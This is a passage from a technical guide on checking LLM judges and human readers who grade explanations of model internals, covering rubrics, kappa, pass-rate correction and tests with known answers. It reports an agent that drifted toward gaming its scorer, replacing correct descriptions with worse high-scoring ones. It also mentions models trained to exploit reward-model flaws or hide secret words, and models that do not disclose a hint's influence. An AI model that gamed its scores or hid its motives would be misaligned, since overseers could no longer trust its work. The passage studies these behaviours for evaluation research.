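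| 4. Score how specific each claim is, whether or not it is true: 0 if it fits most passages of this kind ("uncertain about its calculations"), 1 if it fits this passage but no particular part, 2 if it picks out a particular step, name or detail. | Vague truths pass an accuracy check, and judges may mistake detail for truth. |
| 5. Say whether any of the text-only answers makes the same claim. | Copied text counts as specific and correct. |
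| 6. Do not give an overall score. | Judges weigh faults differently, and a sum can rank a false answer above a vague one. |

The judge grades each explanation in four calls. Line 1 comes first, in its own call. Lines 2 and 3 share a call, and lines 4 and 5 get one each, so that the specificity score and the text-only answers don't influence the check for truth.

Line 5 asks the judge to match a claim against real text-only answers instead of asking whether a reader could have guessed it. Judges would probably answer the second question badly, because they have already seen the claim and hindsight could bias them. Matching is easier, but it is a strict test, and an explainer may lose credit for something it did read from the activation.

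A program can then report the share of claims that the judge marked as contradicted and the share it couldn't assess. It can also count the supported claims that score 2 for specificity and match no text-only answer. In the arithmetic example, only A could count, and only if no text-only answer named the same step.

An evaluator should tune the draft rubric on hand-graded cases before relying on it. Adding graded examples to the prompt may also help a little. When Rao and Callison-Burch added five examples to a prompt for grading chemistry answers, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 verdicts improving and 32 getting worse.

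A better-worded rubric still doesn't give the judge ground truth about the model's internals. In the arithmetic example, the judge marks A as supported because the model's later output expresses doubt about the product. The model may also have represented doubt about the subtraction without expressing it in the output. In that case, the judge would reject B even though it is true.

A rubric also can't show whether an explanation came from the activation. If one oracle reads an answer from the activation and another guesses the same words, the judge has no basis for grading them differently. The evaluator therefore still needs to run the oracle with different activations and with no activation.

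## Measuring a judge against human labels

To check whether a judge grades as its rubric intends, evaluators have people label some of the same explanations and compare those labels with the judge's grades. This mainly tests whether the judge applies the criteria as a careful reader would, not whether the explanations are accurate.

### The procedure

Evaluators first have to decide which label to check. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) recommends checking the final labels behind the reported results, because a pipeline can get most individual decisions right and still combine them incorrectly. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test for evaluation awareness, a transcript counted as aware if the judge flagged any of 50 explanations. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of explanations, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 40% of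 transcripts.

The next step is to draw the sample of explanations. If 2% of explanations mention deception, a random sample of 200 will include about four that do, too few to show whether the judge recognises them. Evaluators should therefore add rare cases on purpose, along with hard ones, such as explanations that are nearly right or true but vague. The sample should also cover every explainer they plan to compare.

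If a sample deliberately includes a larger share of rare cases, its results need to be weighted. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 10,000 explanations, and people label 100 of the flagged ones and 100 of the rest. They agree with 80 of the flags and find two positives among the rest that the judge missed. Within the sample, the judge caught 80 of 82 positives, or 98%. But each labelled explanation stands for three in the flagged group and 97 in the unflagged group. Across all 10,000, the judge therefore caught about 240 positives and missed about 194, which means it caught only 55%. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on just two missed cases, so it would be worth labelling many more of the unflagged explanations.

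Two people then label every case independently, without knowing which explainer wrote it or what the judge decided. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) hid the models' names behind shuffled labels such as "Agent A". It also helps if the labellers have no stake in the result. The three annotators in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) had not helped develop the method being tested.

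The two people's agreement should be measured before they discuss their labels. They then go through their disagreements, which often show where the rubric lacks a rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as evaluation awareness, since GPQA is a well-known AI benchmark, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". Two careful people could easily disagree about such cases without a written rule.

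If people still disagree after that, a better judge won't help much. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how expectations affect people's ratings of language models, calls human agreement the practical ceiling for a judge on subjective rubrics. Human–human and human–judge agreement need to be measured in comparable ways, though. The study compared its raters with each other in pairs but compared the judge with the consensus of all three, which gives the judge an advantage because a consensus is less noisy than one person. *RouterInterp* (2026), which explains how a model routes tokens to specialised sub-networks, found no significant difference between human–human and human–judge agreement, but the study was so small that it could easily have missed a real one.

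Once the criteria are settled, evaluators divide the labelled cases into two parts. They adjust the prompt on the first part until the judge agrees well with the human labels, then run the judge once on the second part, the test set, and report that result. All explanations of the same passage should go into the same part, or the test set will include near-copies of cases used to adjust the prompt. If evaluators change the prompt after seeing the test results, they need new test cases.

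The last step is to freeze the judge's model version, prompt and sampling settings, along with the code that reads its verdict. Changing any of these requires another test.

### Agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity

For yes-or-no labels, four statistics are common:

- **Percent agreement** is the share of cases to which the judge and the person give the same label.
- **Cohen's kappa** adjusts that share for the agreement expected by chance.
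- **Sensitivity** is the share of the person's positives that the judge also labels positive.
- **Specificity** is the share of the person's negatives that the judge also labels negative.

The formula for kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that would result if both gave out their labels at the same rates as before but at random. For graded scales, a weighted version counts a disagreement of one step as less serious than one of two.

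Percent agreement is misleading when positives are rare, as raw accuracy was in the SAEBench example. If people label 5% of explanations positive, a judge that labels every explanation negative agrees with them 95% of the time, but its kappa and sensitivity are both zero.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models a hint towards a particular answer and selected cases where the model switched to it. A judge then checked the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for a statement that the hint had influenced the answer. The researchers labelled 100 cases by hand and compared their labels with those of two judges, GPT-4o and the small open model gpt-oss-20b. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report, and the last column adds a judge that always answers "no".

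| | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives found (of 16) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| False alarms (of 84) | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 87% | 84% |
| Sensitivity | 31% | 25% | 0% |
| Specificity | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0 |

The main judge in the study, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with the researchers less often than a judge that always answers "no" would have. GPT-4o had the highest agreement, but only because it produced fewer false positives. It correctly identified one fewer positive than gpt-oss-20b.

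The overall rate from gpt-oss-20b was still nearly right. It labelled 14 cases positive when the true number was 16, because its nine false alarms almost cancelled its 11 misses. A judge like this can give a reasonable total while being wrong about most of the cases it flags. Zaman and Srivastava mainly relied on the cases it labelled negative, and 75 of those 86 labels were correct. They also repeated their analysis using only chains of thought that contained no words from the hint, and the overall trends held. Their conclusions are therefore more secure than the judge's sensitivity suggests.

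Kappa falls as positives become rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, kappa is 0.80 when half the cases are positive and 0.43 when 5% are. A low kappa may therefore be due more to how rare positives are in the sample than to the judge's errors.

Rare positives don't always explain a low kappa. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), two physicians checked a judge on 234 answers from a medical model, looking for signs that researchers had manipulated the model. Each physician agreed with the judge about 82% of the time, with kappas of 0.36 and 0.26. The paper attributes the low kappas to the rarity of positives "rather than genuine disagreement". But the physicians labelled the same answers and, despite the rare positives, agreed with each other 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78, so the judge's disagreement with them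 looks real.

Sensitivity and specificity are more useful than either summary because they show which kind of error the judge makes. The margin of error on each depends on the number of labelled cases of the relevant kind. With 50 positives, a measured sensitivity of 0.9 has a margin of about eight percentage points, however many negatives there are.

### What published checks found

The table below covers checks on tasks close to grading explanations of model internals, including two that use rating scales. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o score from 1 to 5 how clear a pattern each SAE feature has. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models get worse at explaining their own answers after compression. It had 48 people and three LLM judges rate the explanations for trustworthiness and coherence.

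| Question for the judge | Source | Human labels | Result | Held-out cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an NLA explanation refer to a test? | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | 186 explanations | 97% agreement | Paper doesn't say |
| Did an auditor find the cause of a model's misbehaviour? | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | 22 reports | Judge tuned until it matched | No |
| Does a description of a component match its known role? | Khan and colleagues | 110 descriptions | Kappa 0.75 | Paper doesn't say |
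| Does a description of the whole task match the known task? | Khan and colleagues | 62 descriptions | Kappa 0.86 | Paper doesn't say |
| Would a planned experiment test the hypothesis? | Khan and colleagues | 110 plans | Kappa 0.48 | Paper doesn't say |
| How clear is a feature's pattern? | Zeng and colleagues | 100 features | 91% identical scores | Paper doesn't say |
| Does the reasoning say the hint mattered? | Zaman and Srivastava | 100 cases | 80% agreement | In effect, because the prompt came from earlier work |
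| How trustworthy and coherent is a self-explanation? | Wang and colleagues | Ratings from 48 people | No significant correlation | Paper doesn't say |

None of these papers reports tuning a judge on one set of human labels and testing it on another. The higher figures are therefore somewhat less certain, because an evaluator who sees a poor result usually revises the prompt.

The 97% for evaluation awareness is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 186 explanations were positive. If only 10% were, a judge that always answered "no" would have scored 90%. The same paper has better evidence about false alarms. The researchers ran the test on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and the judge flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. In the other 48 transcripts, it flagged none of roughly 2,400 explanations. False alarms are probably more common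 on exam questions, where explanations often describe a test-like format.

The check on 22 reports came from an experiment in which AI agents investigated a model with a hidden motive. The model had been trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an existing grader gave too little credit to agents that identified the cause by examining the model's internals, so they added a clause to its rubric. Two of the researchers then graded the 22 reports, tuned the rubric until the judge matched their grades, and froze it.

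Freezing the judge was good practice, but the researchers had tuned the rubric to produce the match, so the match doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. Even on 22 new reports, a judge with a 13% error rate would match every grade about one time in 20. The new clause may well have fixed a real fault. But it applies only to evidence from inside the model, so if it made the judge too generous, it would most inflate the grades of agents with interpretability tools. This matters because the experiment was designed to test whether those tools help.

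Khan and colleagues' check is the most informative because they had ground truth. They used 84 small transformers built to follow known programs and asked AI agents to explain what each component did. The judges and two graduate students compared each explanation with the correct one. One component computed what fraction of the tokens so far were "x". An agent described this correctly but added that the component attends more to "x" tokens, when it attends equally to all the tokens so far. The description therefore counted as partly correct.

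The students' kappa with each other was 0.80 for component descriptions and 0.96 for task descriptions, so the judges came fairly close to human agreement. In a later round with two more agents, the judges' kappas were similar, at 0.76 and 0.80. These kappas compare the lower of two judges' scores with the lower of the two students' scores. In the later round, kappas between a single judge and a single student ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 on component descriptions, which is a better guide for someone who plans to use one judge.

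The students agreed much less about whether a planned experiment would properly test a hypothesis, with a kappa of 0.46. The judges' kappa was no lower, at 0.48, so the low agreement came from the criterion. Khan and colleagues left this measure out of their benchmark's official metrics and used it only for diagnosis.

#### Where judges and people agreed

Agreement was highest where the judge had something definite to compare or count. Khan and colleagues' judges were given the right answer. Under Zeng and colleagues' rubric, a feature scores 5 if every example fits the pattern and 4 if one or two don't. Their 91% agreement is probably good even allowing for chance. If GPT-4o and the human graders each gave 60% fives, 25% fours and 15% threes, which would fit the study's high average scores, kappa would be about 0.84. Zeng and colleagues also show that GPT-4o and the human graders sorted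 features into four types in similar proportions, but this is weaker evidence, since two graders can use each type equally often and still disagree about every feature.

Clear categories also seem to help judges handle vague explanations. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* had a judge label 500 explanations that models gave of their own answers as disclosing the real influence, making up another reason, or being evasive, meaning vague or generic. The human annotators' average kappa was 0.87, and the judge matched their majority label 93.6% of the time. That match rate covers all three labels together, so the judge may have done worse on evasive explanations.

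Zaman and Srivastava's judge had a similar task but did much worse. It had to distinguish reasoning that credited the hint from reasoning that only repeated the hint or mentioned it to reject it. It was also a small model, and positives were rare. Judging what a text says can therefore still be hard for a model when the answer depends on a fine distinction.

In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and an LLM judge assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The judge and the people mostly agreed about whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful next step, but agreed less about the more subjective question of whether it was brief enough. The people also disagreed with each other about brevity.

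Participants in Wang and colleagues' study agreed reasonably well (Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.71 for ordinary explanations), so human disagreement can't explain the result. The judges used the scale very differently from people. DeepSeek-R1's average trustworthiness scores for ordinary explanations ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 out of 5, while people's ranged from about 2.6 to 3.5. Scores so close to the maximum leave little room to show differences, and Wang and colleagues note that the differences caused by compression were also subtle.

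The lack of a significant correlation is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. The p-values suggest that the comparison used only 12 averages, one for each combination of model and compression method. With 12 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, and the best judges reached about 0.5. The judges may therefore have tracked human opinion moderately well on ordinary explanations. The correlations were weak or negative on counterfactual examples, in which a model rewrites an input to change its own answer.

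These results suggest that, on the draft rubric in the previous section, judges will be most reliable at matching a claim to a text-only answer and least reliable at scoring specificity. Evaluators should therefore put most of their labelling effort into specificity.

### Correcting a pass rate

If evaluators know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate from the number of explanations that pass how many are actually good. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good explanations (a sensitivity of 0.9) and rejects 80% of bad ones (a specificity of 0.8). If 200 of 1,000 explanations are good, the judge passes 180 of them, but it also passes 160 of the 800 bad ones. The pass rate is then 34%, although only 20% of the explanations are good.

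The general formula works backwards from the pass rate:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.34 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.20.

The denominator measures how well the judge separates good explanations from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes both equally often, in which case no correction is possible. When it is small, a slight error in the measured rates causes a large error in the corrected result.

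Even for the judge in this example, an error in the specificity can change the corrected estimate substantially. The same pass rate of 34% would imply that about 7% of explanations were good if the specificity were 0.7, and 30% if it were 0.9. An evaluator who had labelled only 50 bad explanations could not confidently rule out either value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both the human-labelled cases and the test set.

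The formula can also give an impossible answer. With a specificity of 0.8, the judge should pass at least 20% of any set, since it passes that share of bad explanations. If only 12% pass, the estimate is below zero. In a large test set, this suggests that the labelled cases differ from the test cases, for example because the bad explanations in the test set are more obviously bad.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

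A judge's errors may not affect two explainers equally, which matters even to an evaluator who only wants to know which explainer is better. In the next example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both explainers but is more likely to accept a bad explanation from explainer B, perhaps because B's bad explanations sound more plausible.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanations | 40% | 30% |
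| Share of bad explanations that pass | 10% | 30% |
| Passes from good explanations | 0.9 × 40% = 36% | 0.9 × 30% = 27% |
| Passes from bad explanations | 0.1 × 60% = 6% | 0.3 × 70% = 21% |
| Total pass rate | 42% | 48% |

Explainer A is better by ten percentage points, but the judge scores B six points higher. A larger test set would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Correcting both pass rates with the same error rates doesn't help either. If the evaluator measured specificity on a mixture of both explainers' output and got 0.8, the corrected rates would be 31% for A and 40% for B. As long as the judge is better than chance, a shared correction never changes which explainer ranks higher. Correcting each pass rate with the judge's error rates on that explainer's output gives the right figures, which are (0.42 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.40 for A and (0.48 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.30 for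 B.

Evaluators therefore have to measure the judge's error rates separately for each explainer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about comparisons between models. It says researchers should justify using the same correction for different models and report how much the judge's accuracy differs between them, with a confidence interval. It warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the wrong one appear better.

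Measuring the rates separately takes a lot of labelling. To find 100 bad explanations from each explainer in the example, people would have to label about 310 in total. That would be enough to show that the judge passes more of B's bad explanations, since the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Ranking the explainers would take more labels, because the corrected difference of ten points would have a margin of about 13 points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Narrowing that margin to five points would take more than six times as many labels.

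## Reading the explanations by hand

Human labels show whether a judge answers the questions in its rubric correctly, but they can't reveal faults that the rubric never mentions. To find those, someone has to read the explanations. In a project that began in autumn 2025 under SPAR, a research training programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne read descriptions of the first 50 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The descriptions came from Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library for running Paulo and colleagues' standard procedure. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the explainer and the judge.

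### Faults in 50 feature descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne set five criteria for a description. It should account for most of the feature's activations, be one or two short sentences long, still hold when tested on edge cases meant to break it, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 descriptions (38%) failed at least one criterion.

| Fault | Number | Example |
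|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens that miss a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | An account of the input text, for a feature that anticipates a next word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing days of the week and time ranges, where 14 words were enough |

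The feature about applications is the clearest case of a fault that the score misses. Delphi's description of it still got 85.5% on detection.

Such mismatches may be common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that is active on words about cats but makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Among the features they could describe reliably from both input and output, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. Parkhamchuk and Payne's figure of 7 in 50 is much lower, but they counted only features that the output explains better than the input does.

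The 38% depends heavily on the criteria. Delphi shows the explainer only input passages, so its descriptions could hardly have met the requirement about output. If we leave out that fault and the complaints about wording, 9 of the 50 descriptions (18%) were too broad, too narrow or wrong. The sample is also small, which gives the 38% a margin of error of about 13 points. That margin doesn't cover differences between SAEs, because the whole sample comes from one layer of one model.

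### Why the experts' descriptions scored badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an AI agent to write better descriptions. It could test a hypothesis on new sentences, look at weaker activations and steer the model. They compared its descriptions of 27 features with Delphi's and with those of human interpretability researchers, who could also test prompts and steer the model. The embedding score in the table replaces the judge with a model that measures how similar a description is to each passage.

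| Author of the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. In the human-written description, the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That description scored 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

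The extra phrases alone can't explain this gap. Since the short description scored 97.5%, nearly all the active test passages probably contained "so far". The fuller description covers those too, so a careful judge should have accepted them under either one. Perhaps the judge treated "so" and "to" as triggers by themselves, in which case it would have accepted almost any English passage. Its verdicts on individual passages would show whether it did.

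Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer penalises accurate detail. They found that a feature's strongest activations often seem to fit a clear pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. A description that covers the noisy cases needs qualifications, which the judge handles poorly.

The other interpretation is that the experts' descriptions were less usable. A description should help a reader predict what the feature does, so one that a capable reader can't apply has failed, even if it is entirely accurate. The claim that the human descriptions were better also depends on the five criteria, which the experts could see as they wrote.

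The evidence so far is mixed. The experts' embedding scores were nearly as high as the others', which suggests that their descriptions named the right subject but lost marks when the judge had to turn them into yes-or-no answers. But embedding scores barely differ between the three methods, so they may be too coarse to detect real faults. Another human description, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, did well in manual tests but scored 30.5% on detection. Confusion alone should produce a score near 50%, so a score this low suggests that the description led the judge to pick the wrong passages. The experts' description of the applications feature scored 55%, but it was about the model's output, so detection was the wrong test for it.

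Three further tests would help to decide between the readings:

- **Reword the description.** "The phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'" covers the same cases more simply. If it scored close to 97.5%, the original wording was the problem.
- **Give people the judge's task.** In *RouterInterp*, two people labelled the same 150 examples as the judge, without seeing its answers. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the process for 30 SAE features, and GPT-5-mini matched their predictions 97.3% of the time. Neither study compared short descriptions with heavily qualified ones. If people could apply the fuller "so far" description and the judge could not, the judge would be at fault.
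- **Run the feature on new text.** Liu and colleagues have a language model write some prompts that fit a description and some that fall just outside it, then check whether the feature is active only on the first kind. Their score is 2ab / (a + b), where a is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and b is the share of outside prompts that don't. Suppose that "so far" always activates the feature, but so do half of the outside prompts, because they contain "thus far" or "to date". The short description would then score 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67.

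Some explanations may lose marks because of the feature they describe. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts. No description of what those texts have in common could predict such a feature well. Only 6% of the features had this problem, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the work as showing that most interpretable features do.

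They also suggest there is weak evidence that poor features limit the scores and that all three methods are near that limit. Their own results count against this. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent, so higher scores were possible. The experts also did badly on the easiest features, those where a single token accounts for at least half of the activation. They averaged 70.0% across the three scores on these features, compared with 91.6% for the agent.

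### How the agent drifted toward the scorer

The agent could score its own descriptions as it worked, and this influenced how it spent its effort. It rarely used its steering tool, which was meant for features that are about the output, because steering results don't raise detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature, it tested four hypotheses in five rounds, then stopped investigating and tried 45 rewordings in pursuit of a 2% gain. In several runs, it found a correct description partway through and then replaced it with a worse one.

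The researchers added to the pressure by revising the agent's instructions. As they did so, its descriptions came to resemble Delphi's, because the scorer rewarded that. This happened without training the agent on the scores; it was enough to show the agent the scores and use them to choose between prompts. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that every approach they tried moved towards gaming the scoring method.

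They also cite the 0.81 correlation between the agent's scores and Delphi's as evidence that the two have similar styles. This is weaker evidence, because a hard feature would lower both scores whatever the style. Read side by side, the agent's descriptions were usually shorter and easier to read than Delphi's. The agent's mistakes tended to be overly specific hypotheses, while Delphi's were vague but roughly correct. The average scores, 81.6% and 83.8%, don't reflect these differences.

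### A reading routine

Readers should write down the faults they find before they see any scores, because someone who knows that a description scored 97.5% will probably look less hard for problems. It also helps to hide which explainer wrote each text and to mix in controls. Tian and colleagues used controls when they asked people whether generated texts resembled a feature's examples. About a fifth of their items were real examples, and another fifth were texts written for a different feature. The annotators rated all the mismatched texts as unrelated or only weakly related, which is a good reason to trust their other ratings. A reader who accepts many explanations written for other activations is too generous.

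**Choosing what to read.** Reading a random sample shows what is typical, and reading the explanations with the highest and lowest scores shows where the judge may be wrong. Tian and colleagues inspected features that had low interpretability scores but responded reliably to new text. They found that most of these features looked interpretable and that the low scores were mainly noise.

For NLAs, the choice of tokens also matters. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, yet Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer signs of suspicion in the NLA explanations than in the text. They sampled 50 random tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and the remark took up only a small part of the response. Even explanations of tokens next to the remark didn't mention suspicion, so a reader should look at several places, including line breaks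 and the start of the reply.

Reviewers should read each explanation alongside the passage it came from, the judge's grade and the judge's stated reason. If the grade is right but the reason is wrong, the judge may get the next case wrong. Bauer and colleagues advise reading the training data too. They found that an older set of training questions often asked for details that an activation may not contain, which encourages guessing. Replacing that set raised their oracle's overall benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change.

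The test items are also worth reading. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. Inactive passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and was told how many the inactive passages had, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the LLM judges that read the descriptions. Chen found no sign that the judges used this cue, and the result doesn't show that published rankings are wrong. But it does show that a high fuzzing score is possible without a good description. A person who read a few dozen items might well notice the uneven marks.

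**Looking for repeated answers.** Sorting an oracle's answers alphabetically makes stock answers easy to spot, such as the "10" and "12" that one oracle gave for every sum in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. A stock answer doesn't prove that the oracle read nothing from the activations, because, as the paper notes, the right number may have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers.

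An answer is more credible if the oracle repeats it when asked about the same activations several times. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each Taboo question and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the filter kept only 19.4% of the cases and discarded more than half of the cases the oracle would have got right. Answers are most credible when they recur for one activation but not for others.

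Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes and recurring claims in NLA explanations. One practical way to do this is to read the explanations for about ten neighbouring tokens, list the claims that recur and check them against the text. The text can't confirm a recurring claim about the target model's intentions, so such a claim needs support from another method.

**Comparing checkpoints.** Bauer and colleagues recommend reading the output of every new version of an oracle as well as running their benchmark. Two versions are easiest to compare when they explain the same activations and their texts are side by side. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw writing quality decline steadily as their NLAs trained, even as the explanations became more informative. In some early runs without the usual preparatory training, the explanations became garbled while the training score kept rising.

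### Limits of human readers

An NLA explanation can be almost 500 tokens long and take a minute or two to read, so reading the 50 explanations sampled from a single transcript could take well over an hour. This keeps samples small, and a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If a reader finds no examples of a fault in 50 random explanations, the fault could still affect up to about 6% of all explanations.

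Fluent text can also persuade people. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people rated explanations of a system's recommendations. They gave the highest ratings to a set whose statements about the user's preferences and the system's workings could not have been correct, although the differences among the top four sets were small. The LLM raters preferred explanations based on the user's history. Longer explanations got higher ratings from people and LLMs, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.51 respectively. Explanations of activations may well have the same effect, since they are also fluent and hard to check. Reading them beside the source text mainly helps a reader check claims about the text.

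### Crowdsourced ratings

Paying many people for short tasks allows larger samples, but the usual design can't detect descriptions that are too broad. It shows raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asks whether the description fits. Suppose a neuron in an image model is active only on pugs and its description says "animals". Raters approve because every image they see contains an animal, and they never see the cats and horses on which the neuron is inactive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this design measures only recall, the share of the neuron's active inputs that the description fits. It also leaves out the weaker activations.

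Their alternative has raters label which images contain the thing described, then calculates the correlation between those labels and the neuron's activations across the whole image collection. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 per description, so the method reduces the labelling in two ways.

The first is to choose informative images. An image-recognition model that needs little compute predicts which images contain the thing described, and the method is more likely to choose images where both the prediction and the neuron's activation are far from average. It then weights each image to correct for how likely it was to be chosen.

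The second is to allow for raters' mistakes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as lizards. If 1% of images contain a lizard, one rater going through 1,000 images would correctly mark about 9 and wrongly mark about 129, so a single "yes" means only a 6% chance that the image contains a lizard. If raters make mistakes independently, Bayes' rule raises this to 31% after two yeses and 75% after three. The preferred version replaces the fixed 1% with the image-recognition model's estimate for each image.

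In the 2026 version, *Beyond Top Activations*, the first technique cuts the number of images by a factor of about 13 and the second cuts the ratings per image by a factor of about 3, which makes the evaluation roughly 40 times cheaper. The 2025 version reported that it cut the cost by a factor of about 150 and evaluated 1,000 descriptions for $720.

The labels are no longer purely human, though, because the image-recognition model influences them. In the 2025 study, the winning description method had used that same model. This method also won when the starting probability was fixed at 1%, so the model's estimates did not decide the result, but the model had still helped choose the images.

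The tests in both versions used only image networks. The method should also work for SAE features in language models, because their activations are just as easy to record. But Oikarinen and colleagues warn that raters without specialist knowledge may favour simple descriptions over complex ones. Descriptions of a feature's effect on the output need a different test. The method also doesn't suit most oracle answers and NLA explanations, because they provide no activations on other inputs to correlate with the raters' labels.

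## Tests with checkable answers that reduce reliance on a judge

Neither an LLM judge nor a person reading explanations by hand can look up what an activation represents. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by building cases where they know the right answer before the explainer writes anything. The judge then only has to match the explanation to that answer, or guess the answer from the explanation, and a program can count its mistakes.

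Šekrst and Geld argue that a good check is independent of the explanation it tests. Their example of a good check is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of the model's internals suggested that it first represented "Texas" and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If their account had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

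Such experiments take a lot of work for every prompt. Cases with known answers take less work, because one set can test many explainers, and they keep some of the same independence from the judge.

Known answers can also be used to estimate how often the judge is right by luck. Suppose a judge reads explanations of a model that hides "moon" and guesses "ship" for 3% of them. If explanations of a model that hides "ship" contained nothing about the word, the judge would still guess it for about 3% of them, and those would count as successes.

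### Four tests and their scoring

Bazzani and Mossing built or adapted four tests of this kind for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Cases | Source of the right answer | The judge's task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 20 models with 100 prompts each | The word each model learned to hide | Guess three words | Share of explanations with a correct guess |
| Author attributes | 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts, 849 essays | Records of the author's age group, period or native language | List what the explanations claim or imply about the author | Accuracy averaged over the classes, with partial credit |
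| Misleading hint | 438 answers the hint changed and 438 it did not | The model's answer without the hint | Estimate the probability that the hint caused the answer | AUC |
| Silent fabrication | 62 tasks | Missing information, so the model must have made up its result | Score from 0 to 10 how clearly the explanation indicates fabrication | Share scoring 7 or more |

The secret-word test leaves the judge the least room for error. A program compares the judge's guesses with the word, ignoring capitals and endings such as "-ing", so "jumping" counts as "jump". A miss is harder to interpret because, for six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", the basic NLA revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained to explain. A low score at one layer may therefore be weak evidence of what the target model represents.

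#### Attributes the target model can't report

The author test is closer to a real investigation because nobody planted anything in the target model. Its blog posts are grouped by the author's age (three groups), its book excerpts by period (three between 1700 and 1920), and its essays by the author's native language (nine languages). Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time for the blog posts and book excerpts, and about 11% for the essays. Bazzani and Mossing removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

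They also checked that Qwen3-8B could not easily report these attributes itself. They asked it each question in 32 wordings, once with the document and once with NLA explanations of activations from the document. The model did better with the explanations for almost every wording. This check has to be repeated for each new target model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, which leaves less room for explanations to improve accuracy.

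That ability also weakens the test, because Opus 4.8 is the judge. If an explanation quotes an essay, the judge may recognise a Japanese speaker's English from the quotation. The judge is prompted to look for claims made in the explanations, but it can also accept implied ones. The comparison with Qwen3-8B partly addresses this problem, since that model is worse at such inferences and still benefited from the explanations. The comparison doesn't show whether the target model had worked out the author's language, or whether the NLA, which started as a copy of the target model, worked it out while explaining the activation.

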